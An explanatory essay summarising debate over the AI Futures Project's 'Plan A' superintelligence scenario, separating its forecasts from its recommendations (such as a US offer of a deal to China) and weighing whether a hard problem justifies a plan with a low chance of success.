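In "Selective Optimism", Ngo objects that readers of Plan A can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are included for realism. thezvi says many people had this trouble. The AI Futures Project announced the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, but added that it was "plausible enough to aim for", which is a kind of prediction. They told Krier, who made a similar complaint, that they wished they had done better and had written a supplement to separate the goals from the parts included for realism.

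The confusion matters because different claims call for different objections.

| Claim in the scenario | What kind of claim it is | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention | A forecast | Evidence that progress will be much slower or faster |
| The United States offers China a deal | A recommendation | Reasons to think the offer would do harm, or that no effort could make it likelier |
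| China accepts | A forecast that assumes the offer | Evidence that China would be better off refusing |
| Superintelligence arrives in 2040 | A choice made for the story | Very little, since the plan allows a longer wait |

"America would never do it" is therefore, by itself, a weak objection to the second row. Everyone agrees the offer is unlikely, and recommending what people would do anyway would be pointless. The objection becomes strong if it means campaigning can't change the odds. Ngo also suggested removing the dates so that people wouldn't fixate on 2040. thezvi disagreed, because a story without dates is harder to check and critics would have complained about that instead.

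### Hard problems and nimble plans

Hobbhahn at first felt that too many unlikely things had to go right for Plan A to work, and almost automatically concluded that it was "therefore unrealistic". On reflection, Hobbhahn thought the better explanation for this feeling was that "it's a really hard problem" and that Plan A was the best plan anyone had produced so far.

A plan with a low chance of success can be worth pursuing if the problem is hard. If a disease kills 90 percent of patients, a doctor would be wrong to reject a treatment because it saves only one in five. But a hard problem doesn't excuse every weak plan. Some unlikely steps come from the problem itself, such as learning to align superintelligence, and any plan that ends with superintelligence will have to deal with them. Others come from the plan's design, such as persuading Canadians to host China's data centres, and a critic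 can fairly ask for those to be removed. thezvi sensibly argues that a good plan to change the world will involve some unlikely events but shouldn't rely on too many specific ones.

Tyler John had the same first reaction as Hobbhahn and still partly holds it. He wants "more nimble plans", which presumably means plans that commit to less at the start and can change direction more easily. thezvi thinks Plan A has some, but limited, room to recover from failures. A nimbler plan might achieve less if everything went well, but its supporters would have more chances to influence events and would lose less when they guessed wrong. John is also helping to build verification technology, which Plan A needs and a smaller deal could also use.
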